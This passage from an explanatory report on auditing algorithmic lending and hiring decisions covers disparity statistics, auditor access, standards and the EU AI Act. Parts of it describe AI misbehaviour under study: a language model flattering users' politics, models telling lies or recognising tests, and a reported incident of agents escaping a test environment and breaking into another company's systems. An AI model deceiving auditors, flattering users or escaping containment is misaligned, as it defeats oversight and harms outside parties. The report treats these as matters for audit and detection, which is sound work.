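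*An Analysis of the EEOCC "Four-Fifths" Rule* warns that the rule misses many cases of discrimination and also flags many fair practices as discriminatory. For example, if both groups had a 60% chance of approval, two samples of 20 would give a ratio of approval rates below 0.80, and so fail the rule, about 38% of the time. Two samples of 200 would do so less than 1% of the time. With very large samples, the rule can be too lenient. If 6,000 out of 10,000 people are approved in one group and 5,000 out of 10,000 in the other, the ratio is 0.83, which passes, although the difference has a z-score of about 14.

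Under the guidelines, agencies may disregard a low ratio that is based on small numbers and is not statistically significant, and may act on a higher one if the difference is both statistically and practically significant. When the numbers are too small, agencies may consider results from a longer period or from other places that used the same procedure in a similar way.

### What a group result means for one applicant

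If the lender had approved group B at group A's rate, it would have refused 80 people in group B instead of 116. Even if the whole difference were improper, and nobody in group B had benefited from it, it would account for only 36 of the 116 refusals (31%). As with the faulty data feed discussed earlier, this is well short of showing, on the balance of probabilities, that it caused any particular refusal.

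Some of the difference may be legitimate. If people in group B have lower incomes on average, the lender's formula will refuse more of them even though it gives identical applications identical scores. The auditor can allow for this by comparing people with similar incomes and debts. But suppose the supplier often confuses people who share a surname, and shared surnames are more common in group B. Comparing people with the same *recorded* debt would then hide the error that caused the gap.

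The result is no more informative about an individual applicant from group A. Someone in this favoured group could still be refused a loan because of a false $30,000 debt on file.

Group results matter more in discrimination claims. *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion from the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, sets out the three steps of a disparate-impact claim, which alleges that a neutral hiring practice has unequal effects. The claimant must first show that a particular practice caused the disparity. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer does, the claimant can still win by showing that the employer refused to adopt an equally effective alternative with less unequal effects.

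The ratio and z-score help only with the first step, and only if the auditor has isolated the practice responsible. An audit can help with the third step too. If lenders faced the same test, the auditor could rerun past applications with a threshold of 0.75 instead of 0.80 and see whether the gap narrowed. It would be harder to predict how many of the additional borrowers would default, for the reason given above.

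US government support for this kind of claim is shrinking. The Office of Legal Counsel concluded in June that the EEOC's guidelines are unconstitutional because they allow liability regardless of the employer's likely intent and so push employers towards race-based decisions. According to the National Law Review, the EEOC projected that it would issue a final rule rescinding interpretive parts of the guidelines in November 2026, effective January 2027. Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) points out that the liability comes from the statute and will outlast the guidelines.

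For loans the change is more direct. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* explains that the federal credit rule expressly drops disparate impact from 21 July 2026. Opponents have sued over the change. Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized* notes that lenders can still face disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act and many state laws. The statistics can also help a claimant prove deliberate discrimination, according to Ogletree Deakins, an employment law firm.

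In a negligence claim, the group result is useful mainly as a warning to the lender. A lender that saw a ratio of 0.70 and never asked why may have been careless, but the applicant must still show that the carelessness led to the refusal. That connection is fairly strong if a proper enquiry would have uncovered the supplier's errors, but absent if it would have found only a difference in incomes.

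### What the auditor needs to see

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) adds a category called outside-the-box access to the levels of access used for investigating a single decision. It covers information about how people built and used the system, such as training data, documentation and the results of internal tests.

| Access | What an auditor of the lender could learn |
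|---|---|
| Queries only | Whether invented applications with different incomes and debts get different results |
| Model internals | How the formula uses each input, including on applications nobody thought to try |
| Past decisions and data | Approval rates, and how often the debt figure was wrong |
| Documents | Whether anyone had complained about the supplier, and what the lender did about it |

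Casper and colleagues argue that an auditor can prove a fault exists with a finite number of queries, but can't prove that there is none without further assumptions. Their example is a language model that might agree with users' politics to flatter them. An auditor who can only ask questions could try a thousand and still miss the one that triggers this behaviour. If the auditor could examine the network and found no trace of whether the user was liberal or conservative, that would be stronger evidence that the model doesn't behave this way.

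*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors need at least the ability to query a system, because queries provide concrete evidence about the system itself. A lender's documents, by contrast, might describe a carefully designed model that differs from the one it uses. The paper leaves open when an auditor needs more than queries.

Companies often resist giving more access. Google told European lawmakers in 2021 that there would always be better ways to check a system's performance than direct access to its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call that claim unsubstantiated, but a recent experiment suggests it is partly right for one kind of audit.

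Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied the information each received. In one test, the auditors estimated the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups, using 1,650 models built for the purpose. With a reasonably large auditor, raising the number of queries from 4 to 100 cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, while access to the model's internals usually cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because a gap in approval rates depends on the model's outputs. An auditor who wants to apply the four-fifths rule should probably seek more decisions before seeking access to the model's internals.

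These models were artificial and had only five inputs each, so the exact figures may not apply to a bank's models. The experiment also didn't cover documents, which are often the best evidence of fault. Casper and colleagues note that internal test reports can show how a developer responded when it found a problem.

Trade secrecy is a reason to control auditors' access rather than refuse it. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run tests remotely without copying the model, or having them work at the company's offices under confidentiality agreements. Nuclear inspectors already work on site, and financial auditors routinely handle confidential information.

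### When a system looks better under audit

A system can perform better in an audit than in use without anyone intending it. If the lender gives the auditor a cleaned-up set of old applications, the set will no longer contain the supplier's errors, and the model will pass even though it still receives wrong debt figures in daily use.

The company may also be selective about what it shows. Casper and colleagues reported in 2024 that developers did most evaluations of proprietary systems themselves and chose which methods and results to disclose. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (2025) shows that when the audited company chooses the sample, a small change to it can make an unfair system appear to comply. The auditor should therefore draw the sample from the full list of decisions.

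A dishonest company could go further and give the auditor answers that differ from its real decisions. In the larger loan audit, changing 12 of the 400 answers from refusal to approval would raise group B's total to 96 and the ratio to exactly 0.80. The auditor's best protection is to compare some answers with evidence the company doesn't control, such as the letters applicants received. In its simplest form, a formula from *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) gives the chance of catching the company:

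P(detection) = 1 − (1 − m/n)^k

Here m is the number of altered answers, n is the total number of answers and k is the number the auditor checks at random. If 12 of 400 answers were altered, the auditor would detect the deception 26% of the time with ten checks and 95% of the time with 100.

Access to the model's internals helps more in detecting false reports than it did in measuring the gap. Goyal and colleagues ran a second test in which a dishonest developer sometimes reported the model's response to a different input. They scored detectors from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect detection. Detectors given only the model's yes-or-no predictions stayed at about 0.5 however many queries they made. Adding the model's raw score and its internal layers raised the average to roughly 0.69, which is better than guessing but far from reliable.

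A language model may also give false answers or recognise that it is being tested. Goyal and colleagues trained detectors on lies that four models were instructed to tell. Detectors trained on 3,000 examples without access to the model's internals scored 0.90 on average. Those with access to one internal layer scored 0.92 with only 100 examples and 0.98 with 3,000. But detectors with full access that averaged 0.99 on the kinds of lies they were trained on scored only 0.67 on unfamiliar kinds. An auditor who reports that a detector found no deception should therefore state which kinds of deception it was trained to recognise.

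*Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) examines when an auditor can use prior knowledge of the right answers to catch a manipulated audit. It also warns that a company can change its model for the worse after a one-time audit. If the company kept both versions, comparing the model in the decision record with the one the auditor tested would reveal the change.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

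Organisations pay for most outside audits of their own algorithms, according to *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026). The paper grades an auditor's independence. Self-review ranks lowest, followed by review by a second team that reports to the same managers, then by an outside firm that the organisation pays. The highest grade goes to an auditor whom someone else appoints and pays and who has enforceable rights of access. American lenders commonly hire the firms that check them for violations of fair-lending law, according to National Mortgage News' *CFPB sued over new rule that would weaken fair-lending laws*.

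Such a firm may do honest work, but it knows that it could lose next year's contract if its report is harsh. It may also have a product to sell. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, discuss unreliable data and other problems with the bias audits that New York City requires of employers. They work for a company that has built software to automate those audits. They learned about the problems partly through that work, so it would be silly to ignore what they know because of their commercial interest.

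Internal auditors can test a system before release, question the engineers and stop a mistake before it hurts anyone. Inioluwa Deborah Raji, who helped develop a framework for internal audits in 2020, has also worked on the case for outside ones. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) considers how to design a system of third-party audits. Casper and colleagues credit Raji and colleagues with identifying five general limitations of algorithmic audits: their scope, the auditor's independence, access, professional standards, and whether the public gets to see the methods and results.

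An outside auditor can be independent and still have too little access. Goyal and colleagues describe the only external investigation of an incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They had to keep to seven questions agreed in advance, could not query the main model involved, and had to let OpenAI remove non-public information from their report. Their findings on those questions may be sound, but a court should not treat the lack of findings on other questions as evidence that nothing else went wrong.

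Independence has a technical side when the auditor is itself an AI system. *Who Audits Whom* points out that an auditor built on the same model as the system it checks is likely to share its blind spots. If the system misses a fault with probability p₁ and the auditor misses it with probability p₂, the chance that both miss it is

p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)]

where ρ is the correlation between their misses. If each misses 10% of faults and their misses are unrelated, both miss only 1%. With a correlation of 0.5, both miss 5.5%. A lender that described the second audit as an independent check would be overstating its value more than fivefold.

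### Audit reports as evidence

A lender could use an audit report to show that it took care. The report is most persuasive if the auditor finished it before the disputed refusal, tested the version of the model that was used for that refusal, and looked for the kind of mistake the applicant complains about. An excellent score on the four-fifths rule would not help this lender much, because the applicant is complaining about a wrong debt figure. A report showing few errors in the supplier's data would help more, even if this applicant's record contained one of them.

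The same report can help the applicant if it contains a warning. If the auditor had recommended checking large debts against bank statements, the lender would need a good reason for not doing so. Cost might be a good reason if the check came to $500 per application and the loan was small, but it would be hard to justify skipping a $2 check.

This gives companies an incentive not to test their systems, since without a test there is no report for a claimant to use against them. A court can respond by asking what a reasonable organisation would have tested, and the Canadian prison service lost in *Ewert* partly because it had not checked tools it had reason to doubt. Under the EEOC's guidelines, agencies may also infer adverse impact from an employer's failure to keep the required data if the employer has fewer workers from a group than the labour market would suggest. Companies that do test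 may still try to keep the reports confidential by commissioning them through their lawyers, and courts then have to decide whether legal privilege covers the reports.

Providers may hold the most revealing audits, because each employer or lender sees only its own applicants. *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026) reports that a federal judge has refused to dismiss discrimination claims against Workday, which sells hiring software. The ruling does not establish that the software discriminated, but a provider defending such a claim can expect requests for any tests it ran.

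An audit carried out after the refusal can also test whether a check would have caught the wrong figure. The replay proved only that the figure caused the refusal. An auditor could send the supplier 100 figures known to be wrong and ask it to confirm them. If the supplier corrected 70, a query from the lender would more likely than not have exposed the applicant's error too. The lender might fairly object that a supplier facing a lawsuit checks its files more carefully than it did before.

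## Standards for auditing high-risk systems

An auditor can invent the criterion for an audit or take it from a standard, a set of requirements published by a recognised body. A published standard makes it harder for a company to pick a test that it knows it will pass. But two companies that follow "an AI standard" may have done different things, because some standards cover how an organisation manages its work, some cover what a system must do, and some cover how auditors must work.

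The standard helps the refused loan applicant if a company that followed it would have kept evidence about that one refusal. The most useful evidence would be the debt figure and its source, the model version, the threshold, and anything the lender knew about the supplier's mistakes.

| Standard | What it governs | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | How an organisation manages AI | Published in 2023 |
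| EN 18286 | How a provider manages quality under the EU AI Act | Published in July 2026 |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | How an organisation manages the risks of AI | Version 1.0 published in 2023; voluntary |
| ISO/IEC 24970 | What a system can log | Final draft in June 2026 |
| prEN 18229-1 | What a high-risk system can log under the AI Act | Draft; publication forecast for May 2027 |
| IEEE 7001 | How transparent a system is | Published in 2022 |
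| ISO/IEC 42006 | How auditors certify organisations under ISO/IEC 42001 | Published in 2025 |

### What a management certificate proves

ISO/IEC 42001 (*Information technology*, 2023) is a management standard for any organisation that provides or uses AI. An organisation that adopts it sets a policy, assesses its risks, chooses controls, checks whether they work and corrects what went wrong. One of the 38 controls in its annex covers event logs, which the organisation should keep at least while the system is in use. But the organisation decides what to log, and it can leave out a control if it gives a reason. A lender could satisfy the standard by logging an applicant's score but not the debt figure.

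A certification body, usually a private firm paid by the organisation, examines a sample of documents and interviews staff before issuing a certificate. The certificate normally lasts three years, with yearly checks. It shows that the auditors found a working management system within the scope printed on it. If that scope is the lender's customer-service chatbot, the certificate is irrelevant to the loan. If it includes credit scoring, the auditors may have checked that the lender had a procedure for reviewing its suppliers, but not that this supplier's figures were right.

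The records supporting the certificate may help the applicant more than the certificate itself. Like an audit report, they might contain a warning about the supplier that managers ignored. Without the standard, the lender might never have written that warning down.

ISO/IEC 42006 sets out the expertise that certification bodies' auditors need and how to calculate the length of an audit. These requirements make a certificate more trustworthy, and they give a claimant's lawyer grounds to challenge one if the auditors knew nothing about credit models. They don't add any information to the applicant's file.

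The American equivalent of a management standard is the AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency. It divides the work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. NIST does not certify anyone, so a company's claim to follow the framework usually rests on its own assessment. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to revise the framework. A company that followed the framework closely would document its risks and who was responsible for them, which could help to prove a breach, but it could do this without recording any individual decisions.

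### Standards for logs and transparency

ISO/IEC 24970 comes closer to what the applicant needs. According to StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, it covers the capabilities a system needs to log events and a common model for the information in the log. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, reported in June that ISO/IEC 24970 had reached its final draft. The European logging standard, prEN 18229-1, had only reached enquiry, when national standards bodies comment on a draft. CEN and CENELEC, the two European bodies responsible, forecast publication on 30 May 2027, about six months before the AI Act's logging duties begin for hiring and credit scoring.

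The European draft includes requirements on using risk management to identify which events to log, according to VDE, a German engineering association. The log's usefulness will therefore depend heavily on which risks the provider considered. A provider worried about false input data would probably log each figure and its source, while one worried only about hackers and crashes might log neither and could still argue that it had followed the standard.

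CEN-CENELEC has also shortened its procedure because the standards are late. According to its *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), a draft that does well at enquiry can skip the final vote, and any comments are then left for the next version. If the logging standard skips that vote, a suggestion that it list specific fields for credit decisions might come too late for the first edition.

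IEEE 7001, a standard from an international engineering association, rates a system's transparency from 0 to 5 separately for each of several audiences, including users, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. Separate ratings make sense because an explanation that satisfies a customer may be useless to an investigator. But the standard leaves buyers or regulators to decide how much transparency is enough, so a lender could use it to accurately report that its system was nearly opaque to investigators.

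### Who assesses a system under the AI Act

Before a high-risk system goes on the EU market, its provider must carry out or arrange a conformity assessment. Some assessments involve a notified body, an independent organisation that a national authority has approved to do them. Article 43 of the EU AI Act determines who does the assessment.

| Type of system | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Hiring, credit scoring and the other Annex III uses apart from biometrics | The provider |
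| Biometric systems, if the provider has fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's own specifications | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses |
| Other biometric systems | A notified body, or a public authority for some official users |
| Products under Section A of Annex I, such as medical devices | Whoever the law on that product requires |

Providers of hiring and credit-scoring software therefore assess themselves, even if they ignore every standard. The procedure, in the EU AI Act's *Annex VI*, has three parts:

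1. The provider verifies that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements.
2. It examines the technical documentation to see whether the system complies.
3. It verifies that the design process and the plans for monitoring the system after sale match the documentation.

The provider then signs a declaration of conformity on its sole responsibility.

The self-assessment is more than paperwork, because the Act separately requires providers to test a system before sale against measures and thresholds they set beforehand. But it happens before the system has made any decision about this lender's applicants. It also leaves out most of what went wrong with the loan, since the provider does not assess the lender's threshold of 0.80, its data supplier or the 90 seconds it gives its reviewers.

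Annex VII, in the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), gives a notified body stronger powers. The body can get full access to the training and testing data where relevant, demand further tests, and run its own if the provider's are unsatisfactory. It can examine the trained model only after other reasonable means have failed. If satisfied, it issues a "Union technical documentation assessment certificate", which shows that it has examined the documentation of a type of system, not individual decisions such as those on loans.

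The technical documentation could be valuable evidence against a provider. Under Annex IV it must include the reasons for key design choices, a description of the input data the system needs where appropriate, and test reports dated and signed by the people responsible. If a signed report showed that small errors in the debt figure often reversed decisions, and the provider left this out of its instructions to lenders, the applicant could show what the provider knew, when it knew and who had been told. However, the provider keeps these documents for the authorities, so the applicant would probably need a court order to see them.

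Under Article 27, a lender deploying a credit-scoring system must produce an assessment of the system's effects on fundamental rights before first using it. The assessment covers the specific risks to the people affected, the arrangements for human oversight, and what the lender will do if the risks materialise. If a lender listed false debt data as a risk and then did nothing about it, an applicant could use the assessment as good evidence of carelessness.

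### What a harmonised standard presumes

A harmonised standard is a European standard written at the European Commission's request. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission first checks whether the standard accurately reflects the Act. If it does, the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. A system that follows the standard is then presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers, although regulators can still prove that it does not. CEN-CENELEC has adopted ISO/IEC 42001 as a European standard, but adoption alone does not create this presumption.

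EN 18286, on quality management, was the first standard to complete the process. Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology rules, dates its adoption to 12 July 2026 and its legal effect to 14 October. *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), by the standards bodies CEN-CENELEC, says that it "changes everything". That is hard to believe of credit scoring, because providers of scoring software could already assess themselves, and a bank that builds its own model can meet most of the quality management duty by following the internal governance rules in financial services law.

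The main sentence of Article 40, which creates the presumption, covers the requirements in Section 2 of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, such as risk management, logging and human oversight. It does not cover the duty to have a quality management system, which is in Section 3. Legislators probably meant to include that duty, because another paragraph of the amended article refers to a presumption for both sections.

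Standards bodies usually charge for their standards, which makes it harder for an applicant to argue that a provider broke one. In a 2024 case about toy safety, the EU's Court of Justice found an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards. The drafting is still hard for outsiders to follow. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), from late November, asks the Commission to make the drafting more open.

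### From legal text to a check

Most of the European standards are still unfinished, so companies need another way to work out what the Act requires in practice. In *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act*, Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (December 2025) proposed a method that sorts the Act's duties into 11 requirements, divides these into 48 smaller ones, and matches them with 66 ways of checking compliance. Each check is either a control, which examines procedures and documents, or a test, which measures how the system behaves. They tried the method on software that the Swedish lorry maker Scania is developing to detect cyberattacks on vehicles.

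Record-keeping goes through the scheme like this:

| Stage | Content |
|---|---|
| Legal text | Article 12: the system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| Smaller requirement | Operational logs |
| Check | Confirm that a logging system is in place |
| At Scania | Log each detection, the rules that triggered it, the SHAP explanations shown to engineers, and any switch to a backup mode |

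An investigator could learn a lot from the logs on the Scania list, but the general check covers only whether a logging system exists. All four checks for record-keeping are controls, as are 53 of the 66 checks overall. The legal text is therefore never translated into a test of whether the records work.

An auditor could test a lender's records by replaying 100 past refusals from them. If only 70 produced the original score, the lender could not account for the other 30, even though it has a logging system.

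Several of the article references are also wrong or misleading.

| Reference in the proposal | What the Act provides |
|---|---|
| Article 18, for keeping logs | Article 18 is about keeping documentation. Articles 19 and 26 are about keeping logs. |
| Articles 27 and 40, for making systems environmentally sustainable | Article 27 makes some deployers assess effects on fundamental rights. Article 40 has the Commission request standards, some of them on reporting energy use. |
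| Articles 12 and 17, for redress | Article 12 covers logging and Article 17 covers quality management. Neither gives an affected person a way to seek redress. |
| Article 14, for a group of checks that includes users' consent | Article 14 covers human oversight and does not mention consent. |

The first mistake could cause real trouble, because someone who looked up Article 18 to find out how long to keep logs would find a ten-year rule for documents instead of the six-month minimum for logs. The example is also slightly unfortunate, because the Act's requirements for high-risk systems do not apply directly to vehicles.

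Buscemi and colleagues present the scheme as a starting point for others to extend, and its basic idea of tying each duty to a specific check is sound. The scheme would be more useful for proving fault if its record-keeping checks included a replay.

### Recorders in automated cars

Rules for automated driving do something that the AI standards mostly avoid, which is to list the events that the machine must store. United Nations Regulation No. 157, in force since 2021, covers cars that can keep themselves in lane on motorways without constant supervision. Each car needs a recorder that stores the type of event, the date and time, and often the reason. The events include:

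- the system switching on or off, and whether the driver overrode it by steering, braking or accelerating
- the system asking the driver to take over
- the start and end of an emergency manoeuvre
- a detected collision
- a severe failure of the system or the vehicle.

After a crash, a court can use the listed data from the recorder to determine whether the person or the software was driving, without any explanation of how the software works. The regulation also requires that the data be protected against tampering and survive a crash of a specified severity.

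A fixed list has an obvious weakness, which is that it helps only with questions its drafters anticipated. This recorder would not have replaced the missing file in Benavides, because it doesn't store what the cameras detected. (The regulation did not apply to that car anyway, because the United States has not adopted it.)

Lending may be an easier case than driving. A regulator could require every lender to store the main fields of a decision record. After a crash, it is clear which few seconds matter, but a lender cannot tell in advance which refusals will end in court, so it would have to record every decision. The records would be small, though. At 10 kilobytes per application, a million applications would take up 10 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick.

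The AI Act already has a fixed list of what must be recorded for remote biometric identification, so extending this approach to credit decisions would not be radical. The approach would be harder to apply to a language model that reads CVs and bank statements, because the record would have to include whole documents.

### Compulsory audits in New York City

New York City's experience suggests that requiring audits doesn't ensure that they happen. Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, bans employers from using certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has examined them for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates. The auditor compares selection rates by sex, race and ethnicity, using the same kind of ratio as the four-fifths rule, but the law sets no minimum ratio.

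For *Null Compliance* (Lucas Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Fewer than 5% of the employers had published an audit, but this does not show that the rest broke the law. New York City's Local Law 144 covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgment, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. An employer whose recruiters make the final choice may conclude that it is exempt, and nobody can tell from its website whether that is right.

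The New York State Comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025. The responsible city department had looked at 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors looked at the same 32 and found at least 17 potential cases. The department relied largely on complaints and had received only two, which is unsurprising because rejected candidates are unlikely to complain about software they don't know exists. Candidates who did know might have struggled to complain, because the city's helpline misdirected three-quarters of the auditors' test calls about hiring tools.

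Full compliance with Local Law 144 would not have helped Danielle Reed much either. A published audit could show her that the tool selected fewer women than men, and would warn her employer of this too. But the audit would not contain her CV, the prompt or the model's output, and the law does not require her employer to keep them.

### Outside auditors for AI companies

The newest American commitments cover companies that build the most powerful models. The White House said on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026 (Reuters, 2026, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the companies will have to choose their auditors up to a month before those standards are settled.

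Internal controls are rules on matters such as who must approve a model's release and who can stop it. An auditor's report on them could matter in a lawsuit over a company's general carelessness, for instance if managers had released a model despite a failed safety review. It would not help the loan applicant, because even if the lender used a model from one of the six companies, the audit would not cover the lender's data, threshold or staff.

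### Whether compliance shows care

A company that has followed a standard will offer this as evidence that it took reasonable care, and courts give such evidence weight. In *Ward v Ritz Hotel* (1992), a guest fell over a balcony railing that was lower than a British Standard recommended. The Court of Appeal treated the standard, though not legally binding, as strong evidence of what was reasonably safe.

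Compliance can protect a defendant in the same way, within limits. In *Baker v Quantum Clothing* (2011), workers in knitting factories had lost some of their hearing at noise levels that an official code of practice allowed. The UK Supreme Court held by a majority that an ordinary employer could rely on the code until the late 1980s. But it restored the trial judge's ruling that two larger companies were liable from an earlier date because they knew more about the danger than most employers. A lender with a clean certificate would be in a similar position to those companies if it had also received many complaints about its data supplier.

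Sometimes a whole industry's practice is too lax. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an American appeals court held the owner of two tugs responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tug owners had fitted radios at the time, but the court did not accept this as an excuse. Its reasoning applies less strongly to a standard that experts have debated than to custom, but a standards committee can also fall behind, particularly in a field that changes as fast as AI.

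Legislators can give standards more weight than courts do. Texas's AI law, in force since January 2026, offers a defence to some companies that substantially comply with a NIST framework for generative AI and discover the violation through internal review. However, only the state's attorney general can enforce that law. The presumption in the EU AI Act is also limited, because it concerns whether a system meets the Act's requirements, not whether a lender took reasonable care over an applicant.

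Breaking a standard doesn't settle a negligence claim either, because the applicant still has to prove causation. If the lender broke the Act's rules by deleting its logs after one month instead of six, the deletion made the reason for the refusal harder to prove, but it did not cause the refusal.

Article 26 of the Act requires a deployer that controls the input data to ensure that it is "relevant and sufficiently representative" for the system's purpose, but does not mention accuracy. A wrong debt figure is still relevant, and one mistake hardly makes the lender's data unrepresentative. The lender could comply with this rule and still be careless, if a reasonable lender would have spent $2 on checking the figure.
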